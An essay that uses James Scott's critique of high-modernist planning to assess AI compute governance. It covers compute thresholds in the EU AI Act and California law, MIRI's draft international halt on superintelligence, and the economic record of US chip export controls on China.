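Scott thought simplified fields and simplified forests rested on almost identical reasoning. In 1970 a fungus attacked corn in the United States, when six hybrids covered 71 per cent of the acreage. Breeders had made most of these hybrids with the same genetic material, known as Texas cytoplasm, which left them vulnerable to the fungus. Plants without it suffered only trivial damage. The fungus was probably centuries old, and a committee of the US National Research Council blamed the uniformity of the crop. Breeders found a remedy in a rare Mexican variety, one of many that farmers with no scientific training had developed over generations.

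American farmers bought those six hybrids from seed companies because the plants yielded well and suited the machines. No dictator forced farmers to plant them. Two of Scott's four conditions for a disaster were therefore missing, and the country had a bad harvest but no famine.

DDT is the closest case in the chapter to a control on chips, because its users also wanted to stop something rather than produce it. Researchers worked out what dose would kill mosquitoes and under what conditions, and health officials around the world sprayed on that basis. Malaria and other diseases fell dramatically. But the chemical also accumulated along the food chain, and birds began to lay eggs with fragile shells. Scientists traced the cause only after ordinary people noticed fewer songbirds outside their kitchen windows and raised the alarm.

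Scott grants that the fall in disease may have been worth the damage. He objects that the harm lay outside the experiments, so nobody could have weighed it in advance. I think this is the best answer to the suggestion that planners need little knowledge when they only want to stop something. They needed little knowledge to kill mosquitoes, but with only that knowledge they could not foresee the harm to birds.

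The rest of the chapter concerns how a research station differs from a working farm. An experiment gets clear results by varying one or two things and holding everything else constant. Researchers who moved their trials onto West African farms complained that they could hardly find plots with uniform soil or plant every site within a few days. Paul Richards, whose work on West African farming Scott relies on heavily, replied that most of a farmer's work is coping with such irregularities.

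Soil tests have a similar problem. A technician takes earth from several parts of a field, mixes it and recommends a fertiliser for the average, which may not be right for any part of the field. Averages also miss very small details. Mende farmers in Sierra Leone, for example, chose a rice with long bristles, against the textbook advice, because the bristles kept birds from eating it.

Jan Douwe van der Ploeg compared two ways of growing potatoes in the Andes. Local farmers work twelve to fifteen separate parcels that differ in height, slope and soil, and they pick varieties to suit each one. Plant breeders start with an ideal potato and tell farmers how to change their fields to suit it, with purchased fertiliser, controlled watering and a fixed timetable. The new potatoes usually failed within three or four years. Most farmers combined the two methods, planting some of the new potatoes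 among the old ones and using dung instead of the standard fertiliser.

Scott does not deny that modern agronomy raises yields enormously. He asks why methods that had apparently worked in temperate industrial countries so often failed elsewhere. In a footnote he observes that rich, well-watered valley land can take uniform treatment without much immediate harm, while fragile, dry hillsides can't. The methods were equally technical in both places, but they failed where the ground varied too much for one set of instructions.

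### Electricity for the village, dams for the valley

Lenin's case differs because his technical project had an openly social purpose. In his writings on farming, he argued that small peasant holdings would give way to large mechanised farms, as hand looms had given way to textile mills. In 1920 he told the Eighth Congress of Soviets that capitalism inside Russia depended on small-scale production, and that only electricity could supply the new technical basis that would undermine it.

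Scott thinks electricity appealed to Lenin partly because of how it works. It is silent and precise, it flows outward from a central station, and engineers have to plan and calculate the whole network in advance. Lenin hoped the socialist state would work in much the same way. He also expected electric machines to do the ploughing, milking and threshing, but he was wrong about much of this, since a tractor can go where there are no power lines.

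Lenin's case shows that a technology can be the means of redesigning a way of life, so we can't tell whether a measure is meant to change society just from knowing that it acts on a technology. But Scott gives much more evidence about Lenin's hopes than about the results of electrification. Electrifying a country is not obviously a failure, and the famine that followed collectivization came from seizing grain and breaking up households.

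The American counterpart was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933. Scott calls it the country's high-modernist experiment, but he cut his chapter on it to keep the book a reasonable length. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay on TVA head David Lilienthal, credits the authority with spectacular engineering. The TVA built a dozen dams and brought electricity to seven states, doing most of the work during the shortages of the Second World War.

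According to *Grand Dams*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by the writer Tom Vanderbilt, the authority's dams were also supposed to bring "social uplift" to people with wood-fired stoves and one-room schools, many of whom didn't want to change how they lived. The authority was evidently very good at building dams but struggled to improve the lives of people nearby.

After 1945, governments and development agencies began hundreds of dam and irrigation projects modeled roughly on the TVA, many of them tied to large farming schemes. Scott says the vast majority of the big agricultural projects of that period failed, and he blames how abstractly their designers worked. His detailed support is a study of only five schemes, so "the vast majority" should be treated with caution.

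### Wheat and raspberries

In a short passage at the end of his chapter on Soviet farming, Scott asks when high-modernist methods work. He grants that central direction can be the most efficient and fair solution for many tasks. His examples include space exploration, transport planning, flood control and aircraft manufacturing, which may need huge organisations under a few experts. Controlling epidemics or pollution takes a central staff who receive standard information from hundreds of places. The same methods work badly for cooking a really good meal or performing surgery.

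His best evidence comes from the collective farms. They did fairly well with wheat, rye, oats, barley and maize, and badly with fruit, vegetables, eggs, dairy products and flowers. Households produced most of those on tiny private plots, even at the height of collectivization.

Wheat needs little attention between sowing and harvest. A combine can cut and thresh it in one pass, and the grain keeps for a long time with little loss. Red raspberries need a particular soil and yearly pruning. Workers must pick them more than once, almost always by hand, and the fruit spoils within hours if packed too tightly or allowed to get warm. Scott jokingly calls wheat a "proletarian crop" and the raspberry the ultimate "petit-bourgeois crop". A large enterprise can grow raspberries, he says, but only if it takes great care of both the plants and the people who tend them.

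The difference in results between wheat and raspberries comes from how much a grower has to notice and adjust on the spot, not from one being technical and the other social, since both are plants. The same distinction applies to much of the rest of the book. Flood engineers can do a great deal from measurements and standard designs, while a potato farmer in the Andes has to make a separate decision for each parcel. The first premise of the exemption argument should therefore be roughly that Scott's critique explains the failure of schemes that try to use general rules to run what people can only run by local judgement.

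Three things complicate this.

The distinction is a matter of degree. Aircraft manufacture is on Scott's list, but workers at Caterpillar slowed production of heavy machinery just by following the official procedures. Fighting an epidemic takes both standard reports and nurses and doctors who can improvise. Every task on the list would probably stop without some unwritten skill, but the tasks differ in how far a central office can get before it needs that skill.

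A task can also come to need more judgement over time. Scott compares wheat on a collective farm to spruce in a managed forest, and for eighty years the comparison held. Then the soil wore out, and foresters needed fertilisers, insecticides and artificial ant colonies to maintain a forest that had once needed no such help. Nobody in 1800 could have seen from the tables that an easy task would become difficult.

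A task that suits central direction may still hurt people. The Soviet state exported 4.8 million tons of grain in 1930 and 5.2 million in 1931, which contributed to the famine of the following years. Officials could take and ship the grain partly because it was sturdy and kept well, the same qualities that made it easy to grow on a huge farm. Financing factories with a confiscated crop that spoils quickly, such as raspberries, would have been much harder. Knowing that a task suits central direction therefore helps to predict whether a scheme will reach its aim, but very little about whether the aim or the side effects will be harmful.

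### Where AI chips and AI research fall

Scott did not write about AI chips, so placing them between wheat and raspberries is an inference from his distinction. Where they fall seems to vary along the supply chain.

Manufacturing an advanced chip resembles making aircraft. A few firms coordinate a very long series of exact steps in clean rooms, where engineers have removed as much natural variation as they can. Plant breeders wanted similar uniformity when they asked farmers to make every field alike. But chip engineers also rely on experience that no manual fully records, which is probably one reason well-funded rivals struggle to copy the process. If so, the chokepoint exists partly because of the practical knowledge that Scott thought planners overlook.

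Counting chips as they leave the factory is closer to growing wheat. The products are nearly identical, and the few producers can send standard reports to a central office, as in Scott's example of pollution control. An official can do this without knowing much about any particular buyer.

Controlling chips gets harder once they have been sold. Scott notes that his comparison between forestry and taxation begins to break down because trees "were not political actors", whereas the king's subjects fled, hid their property or revolted when he demanded too much. Chips are like the trees, but their buyers are like the taxpayers. Officials who want to know whether a trading company is a front have to judge each case separately while people try to mislead them, and general rules won't help them much.

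AI research resembles raspberries, Scott's example of a crop that is hard to farm on a large, standardized scale. Scott argued that no set of formal rules can explain scientific discovery. A mathematician has to write up a proof by strict rules, but finding the theorem takes genius and perhaps a feel gained through practice. An office that tried to steer AI research by approving harmless experiments and forbidding dangerous ones would need much of the judgement that researchers have, and would probably do the job badly.

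Unlike direct supervision, a limit on chips avoids this problem, because officials can enforce it without understanding what any laboratory is working on. But officials who don't understand the research are also poorly placed to predict how researchers will respond to having fewer chips, whether by training smaller models, finding more efficient methods or switching to a different approach.

Some of the work of building frontier AI is also closer to wheat than to raspberries. A large training run keeps thousands of identical processors busy for weeks or months according to a plan, and a chip shortage would stop it directly. The shortage would affect the people who decide what to try next less strongly and less predictably, since much of what they know doesn't depend on having the most hardware.

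## What a control on AI chips has to measure, and why it tends to widen

A limit on chips is attractive partly because officials can enforce it without understanding what any laboratory is working on. The second step of the exemption argument, the claim that a chokepoint measure changes only access to a technical input, depends on this. But governments want to limit what AI systems can do, and they count chips and operations because those are easier to measure. If the count becomes a poor measure of capability, officials have to watch something else as well, and the control is no longer only about chips.

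### Why compute is the easiest input to control

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through compute. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that can cover several football fields. They cite an estimate that about 140 data centres were in the class that trained GPT-4 in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published idea, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few suppliers dominate chip production. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built.

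Sastry and colleagues scored the other inputs on the same properties. They gave algorithms a low score for detectability and gave talent, meaning researchers, a low score for quantifiability. They added that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far a government can control researchers, so their case for governing chips is partly a case for leaving researchers alone.

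Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the limits of controlling compute. Developers need less compute and less money each year to reach a given level of performance, because algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Better ways of splitting a training run across several sites would also make large data centres less necessary. Some specialised models are powerful without being large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. Sastry and colleagues cite Scott's book in their warning about concentrated power.

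### What the thresholds in law trigger

When a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model, and it can change the threshold without putting the whole law through Parliament again. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

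The US federal government has dropped its own thresholds. In May 2025, a few months after Executive Order 14110 ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework. This export rule, issued that January, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide when a developer needed a licence to send a trained model abroad.

The EU and California use their thresholds to decide which models officials should examine, not to limit the size of training runs. A rough number may be good enough for that. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the European Commission can still designate it. Errors matter more under a cap, because the number alone determines what people may build.

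### A number that stands in for danger

A compute threshold is a state simplification in Scott's sense. It reduces an AI system to the amount of arithmetic used to train it, much as the German foresters reduced a forest to the timber it would yield. It leaves out the quality of the data, the method, the safeguards and what people do with the finished model.

Compute is a defensible measure, because more of it generally produces more capable models and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as one tool that regulators should combine with others, such as tests of capability or the number of users. The best-known draft of a global halt comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The team would have preferred to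 limit what a trained system can do, but it settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also shows how a law can turn a simplification into proof of intent. The draft's numerical limits on training are a rough proxy for danger, but if somebody exceeds them without authorisation, the parties must assume that the aim was to create artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

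In the best-known attack on compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, to write a number into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also lists three things that weaken them. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives comparable abilities for much less compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run. Compute used for inference, which means running a trained model, does not count towards the thresholds.

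Since Hooker wrote, developers have built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the same trained model can do better with more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, since a model below the line might, with enough inference, match one above it. But performance tends to level off, and a model of GPT-4's standard might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute without a lot of further research.

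Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward because it depends on what each user does with the model. Officials could find a model's training compute in the developer's records, but to measure inference compute they would have to know how customers were using the model. That would extend the control from producers to users, as the pseudoephedrine laws did when pharmacists began to keep logbooks.

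### How quickly the number goes out of date

Algorithms have been improving fast enough that the same compute threshold corresponds to more capable models within a few years. The usual estimate, from 2024, is that the compute a developer needs for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The price of chips for a given amount of computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

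A newer estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in a simple way:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods that went into it. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share the same methods and differ in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* had been rising by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a reduction of about sixfold a year in the compute needed for a given capability.

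The range around this figure runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Two of the Llama families imply a four- or fivefold reduction per year, but the third implies a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold reduction, with a range of three to forty. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast for large and small training runs, because they lacked the data to check.

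Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows how much compute a developer would need for an equally capable model in three years, and whether the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models would still stop it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | Would a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | No |
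| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10²³ | No |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10²⁰ | No |

The two central estimates, threefold and sixfold, fall on opposite sides of the cap. Nobody who set a limit today could be confident what it would forbid in three years.

Something like this has already happened to the 10²⁴ figure. *Taking control* (2023) proposed it as a global cap and described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. When the MIRI team chose the same number two years later, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art and had taken only three times that much compute.

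### The same line also catches too much

Efficiency makes a fixed threshold too lenient. Rising spending has the opposite effect, because developers keep putting more compute into their models, which pushes more of them over the line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts, from April 2025, that 165 models will have exceeded the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶. It also projects that the number crossing each line will grow every year. A duty that lawmakers meant for a few frontier developers would then cover a fairly ordinary part of the industry, and regulators might not have the staff to enforce it.

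So the threshold errs in both directions. It lets through efficient models that can do what worried lawmakers, and it catches large models that are no longer remarkable. Raising it would spare more of the large models but let through more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Better measures exist in principle. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes "effective compute" favorably, a measure that adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. To calculate it, though, officials would have to know which algorithms a developer had used, and much of the appeal of counting chips was that they didn't need to know this.

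### From large clusters to small ones

The equation that Ho and colleagues used also explains why a lasting cap tends to widen. A government that caps compute fixes one term, but capability still goes up as methods improve. By their central estimate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year under a cap, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is roughly half of the 0.55 or so that the most capable models have been gaining each year.

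That probably overstates it. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments that use a lot of compute, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a chip shortage should slow progress on methods too. But unless it stopped that progress, a government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the compute limit or restrict the methods.

Lowering the limit on training compute brings smaller clusters under control, as the MIRI draft shows. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for any above 10²². To enforce this, it would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which the drafters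 thought too slow to be practical.

If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, officials would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate to keep the same safeguard. The limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two, and less than one after three. Small clusters are also harder to find. The drafters expect that inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything under 100 might be quite difficult.

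If the controls kept widening, they would eventually reach ordinary computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), the MIRI team hopes that a halt could exempt consumer machines, unless dangerous AI came to need very little compute. The team doubts that anyone could monitor consumer machines and thinks it would be wrong to try.

### From chips to research

To avoid that outcome, the draft restricts research. The drafters admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for it. First, the compute that a given capability requires is falling steadily. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps, which could arrive with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Third, some approach other than deep learning might succeed with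 far less compute, and a limit on chips would then do very little.

The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for training models outside monitored facilities or for getting around the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

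An international body would divide this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Verification could include interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. The control would then cover the people whom Sastry and colleagues thought should be left alone, and it would depend on tracking the input that they rated hardest to quantify.

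The draft's hardware rules also extend beyond AI. Countries outside the agreement would need authorisation to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Chipmakers introduced the 28-nanometre process around 2011, and many ordinary products use chips made with it.

Some provisions keep the draft narrow. It would not restrict applied research, including work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, and companies could keep running existing models under supervision. The drafters hope the research rules would do almost no damage outside AI, though they concede that the rules might have to be somewhat broad within it.

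With cold medicine, Congress regulated bulk ephedrine first and extended the rules to shoppers eighteen years later, by closing one gap after another. The MIRI drafters instead saw the gap in advance and put the wider control into the first version. They are among the strongest supporters of a halt, yet they don't believe a lasting one could work by changing access to chips alone. This is good evidence against the second step of the exemption argument.

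The draft also allows the controls to widen further. The head of the technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either government could therefore stop a change from becoming permanent, but this safeguard protects those two countries better than anyone else.

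MIRI has not softened its position since. Its *Summary* (2026), published in May, presents the same agreement and repeats the belief behind it, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. The abstract of the conference version, published in July, still warns that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

### When a control need not widen

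A government can let a control lapse instead of widening it, as happened with the federal thresholds in the United States when a new administration no longer wanted them. Whether it has to widen a control that it keeps depends on the control's aim and how long it must last.

Efficiency matters much less if the aim is to oversee whichever models are the most capable at a given time. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between a particular level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, and the frontier, which has kept getting more expensive. As long as larger training runs still produce better models, the leading models will probably come from a few developers with enormous compute. A regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier moved, keep the number of regulated companies small and ignore everyone else. This approach suits reporting duties well but not a halt, whose supporters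 fear a particular level of capability no matter how little it costs to reach.

A halt could stay narrow if it were short. Suppose governments capped new training at 10²⁴ FLOP when the best models needed 10²⁶. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, developers would need a little over four years to match those models under the cap. If it fell sixfold, they would need about two and a half. During that time governments could leave the cluster limit unchanged and researchers unrestricted, provided they also limited further training of existing models. Anyone who wants a pause to buy time, as Weinberg thought technological fixes could, might reasonably settle for this. But researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers could apply them all at full scale on the day the cap ended.

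The MIRI team accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubts it would be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to make such systems safe. Its draft agreement has no end date, and the team expects that the halt might last for decades. Nobody knows whether methods could keep improving at the present rate for that long. If they did, and that rate were only threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years. The 16 chips that the draft allows anyone to own could do that much computation in little more than a day.

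## Effects on economies: the record of chip export controls

Nobody has tried a global cap on training compute, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This milder control on the same input is the best available test of the second step of the exemption argument, that such a measure changes only access to an input.

### Four years of rules and reversals

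The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, whose stated aim is to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The first rules covered chips that were very fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. French peasants had similarly avoided the window tax by building houses with fewer windows.

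In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links between chips, and the H800 became restricted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade lawyers' summary, describes the package as an effort to close loopholes and mentions press reports that updates would follow at least annually. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had plenty of memory.

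The next addition, a December 2024 rule, created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The categories covered chipmaking equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more products made abroad. In January 2025, a few months after analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It covers customer checks by foundries, which make chips to order, and by the firms that package the chips. The AI Diffusion Framework, issued the same month, sorted countries into tiers, but the government never enforced it.

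After that, American policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government relented, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and were urging companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

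In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS attached in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sent to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own users. A 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States.

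In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China began to admit some of the chips case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

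Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and still needed Beijing's permission to cross the border, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS had released another rule, on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

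The American government has loosened its chip export controls as well as tightened them. It relaxed two restrictions, and both times the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the newly allowed chips.

### Why a chokepoint gives others a reason to build around it

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explained this reaction before the chip rules existed. Businesses that want efficiency tend to create networks with a few hubs, because well-connected hubs attract more connections. Although nobody designs these networks as instruments of power, a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut off a rival (the "chokepoint effect").

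A government also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States could use the banking system to exclude foreign firms because the Treasury had an office for doing so. It had no similar body that could make internet companies exclude people, so it used the internet mainly for surveillance. In the chip trade, BIS can exclude foreign firms through its licensing system.

Other states then begin to think about networks strategically too. A state stays in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and being cut off, or fearing it, adds to the drawbacks. The state may isolate itself, turn the network against the stronger state or help to build another one. For example, after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China seems to have reconsidered its whole dependence on foreign chipmakers.

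The same reasoning applies to private firms. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a worse domestic chip that didn't run its existing software. Once the American government could stop the next delivery of foreign chips, the domestic chip had the advantage of a more secure supply, even if it performed worse.

A state with a reason to replace a supplier may still be unable to do so, however. Farrell and Newman make no precise predictions about what rivals will do or how long it will take. With chips, the difficulty depends on which hub the state has to replace. Chinese engineers can design an AI processor in a few years, but it is much harder to make millions of them without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch government has never let the company sell to China.

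### American suppliers and their customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by the economists Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), has the most careful measurement of the effects on companies. It studies what happens when BIS puts a Chinese firm on a restricted list, such as the Entity List. American exporters must then get a licence to supply that firm, which BIS usually refuses. Many of the American suppliers make electronics, so the mechanism is similar to that of the October 2022 chip rules, but the figures below are not estimates of those rules' effects.

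Their design uses the fact that BIS listed firms at different times. For each listing, they compared the firm's American suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. Comparing exporters with exporters helps remove the effects of the 2018–2019 tariffs, which hit both groups.

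The suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms, as the law required, but they also dropped other Chinese customers, which it did not require. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese firms 50 to 75 per cent more often and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared a lawful customer might be listed next or might pass the goods on, which could make the supplier liable.

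The suppliers did not find replacements. In the three years after a listing, they gained no significant number of customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The effects on their business, relative to comparable firms, were considerable:

| Measure | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Cash flow | Lower by 20% of its average |
| Operating profit | Lower by 25% of its average |
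| Number of employees | 6.6% lower |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks lent the suppliers less, for shorter periods and at higher rates. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent in the twenty days after a listing, an average loss in market value of $857 million each. Multiplying that by the 156 suppliers in the sample gives the paper's headline figure of $130 billion. This figure is investors' early estimate of future losses, and it covers events from 2010 to 2022. At the end of 2022, American listed companies were together worth around $40 trillion.

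In a later paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

Crosignani and colleagues estimate the costs to firms but not the value of any military advantage, so their results don't settle whether the controls are worth these losses. They mention theoretical work in which a leading country can gain from such controls even though the controls destroy some of its own firms' value.

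Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, who campaigned against the restrictions, said in 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had gone from 95 per cent to nothing. But Nvidia's case differs from the average because demand for its chips elsewhere has mostly exceeded what it can get made, so it can sell to other buyers. The H20 charge was painful because Nvidia had designed that chip for China and could not easily sell it to anyone else. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia replied that the rule will have no effect because of its backlog of orders. Both have reasons to be wrong, and the actual effect will depend on how long the shortage of chips lasts.

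### How much of China's substitution is due to the controls

Listed Chinese firms adjusted faster than their American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and had about as many suppliers as before. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. For years, Chinese firms bought lithography machines from ASML that had no American substitute, until the Dutch government restricted more of these sales too.

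Spending on Chinese chip manufacturing also rose steeply. According to the trade association SEMI, China bought $49.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, about 42 per cent of the world total. That year the state started the third phase of its main chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. The results for AI chips were modest at first. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By August 2026 James judged that it was too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market.

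The controls do not account for all of this. The first phase of the investment fund dates from 2014, and the *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials. Both came before the ZTE case that Farrell and Newman describe as a turning point. Analysts found that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was already making 7-nanometre chips in July 2022, three months before the October rules. Some of the equipment China bought in 2024 was for older types of chip, and companies were presumably stockpiling some of it before the next restriction.

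The New York Fed study avoids part of this problem by comparing listed and unlisted Chinese firms. A national subsidy should help both groups alike, but their supply chains moved together before the listings and separated afterwards. However, BIS listed Huawei and SMIC partly because they mattered to China's ambitions, and Beijing would probably have supported them anyway for the same reason. The timing suggests that the listings made a difference, but it can't show how much Beijing would have spent without them.

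The controls probably had their largest effect on demand for Chinese chips. Beijing had subsidized a domestic chip industry for eight years, but Chinese AI companies still bought almost entirely from Nvidia. Industrial policy could build factories, but it struggled to attract customers who had a better option. By removing that option, the controls also removed most of the argument within China for letting companies choose their suppliers.

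The H200 episode fits this explanation. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Washington had licensed ten of these companies to buy them. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even as demand for computing power grew. American officials could withdraw their own restriction, but they couldn't restore the trade. Scott advised planners to prefer measures that are easy to undo. BIS can rewrite an export rule quickly, but the rule's effects on a rival's planning evidently last longer than the rule itself.

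### Did the controls do what they were for?

A control with large side effects may still succeed. The evidence that chip export controls have held China back is fairly good for computing power and weaker for AI models.

In a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters, the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the measured performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's clusters, and those with secretive owners are the most likely to be missing. American companies would have spent more than Chinese ones even without controls. But Chinese companies that have money and want Nvidia's chips have repeatedly gone without them, so the controls must explain some of the gap.

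Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the best American models on its capabilities index, with a range of four to fourteen months. Supporters of the controls can point out that no Chinese model led the index in that period, while critics can answer that seven months is a small lag after four years of restrictions. Neither side knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese developers were already behind before 2022.

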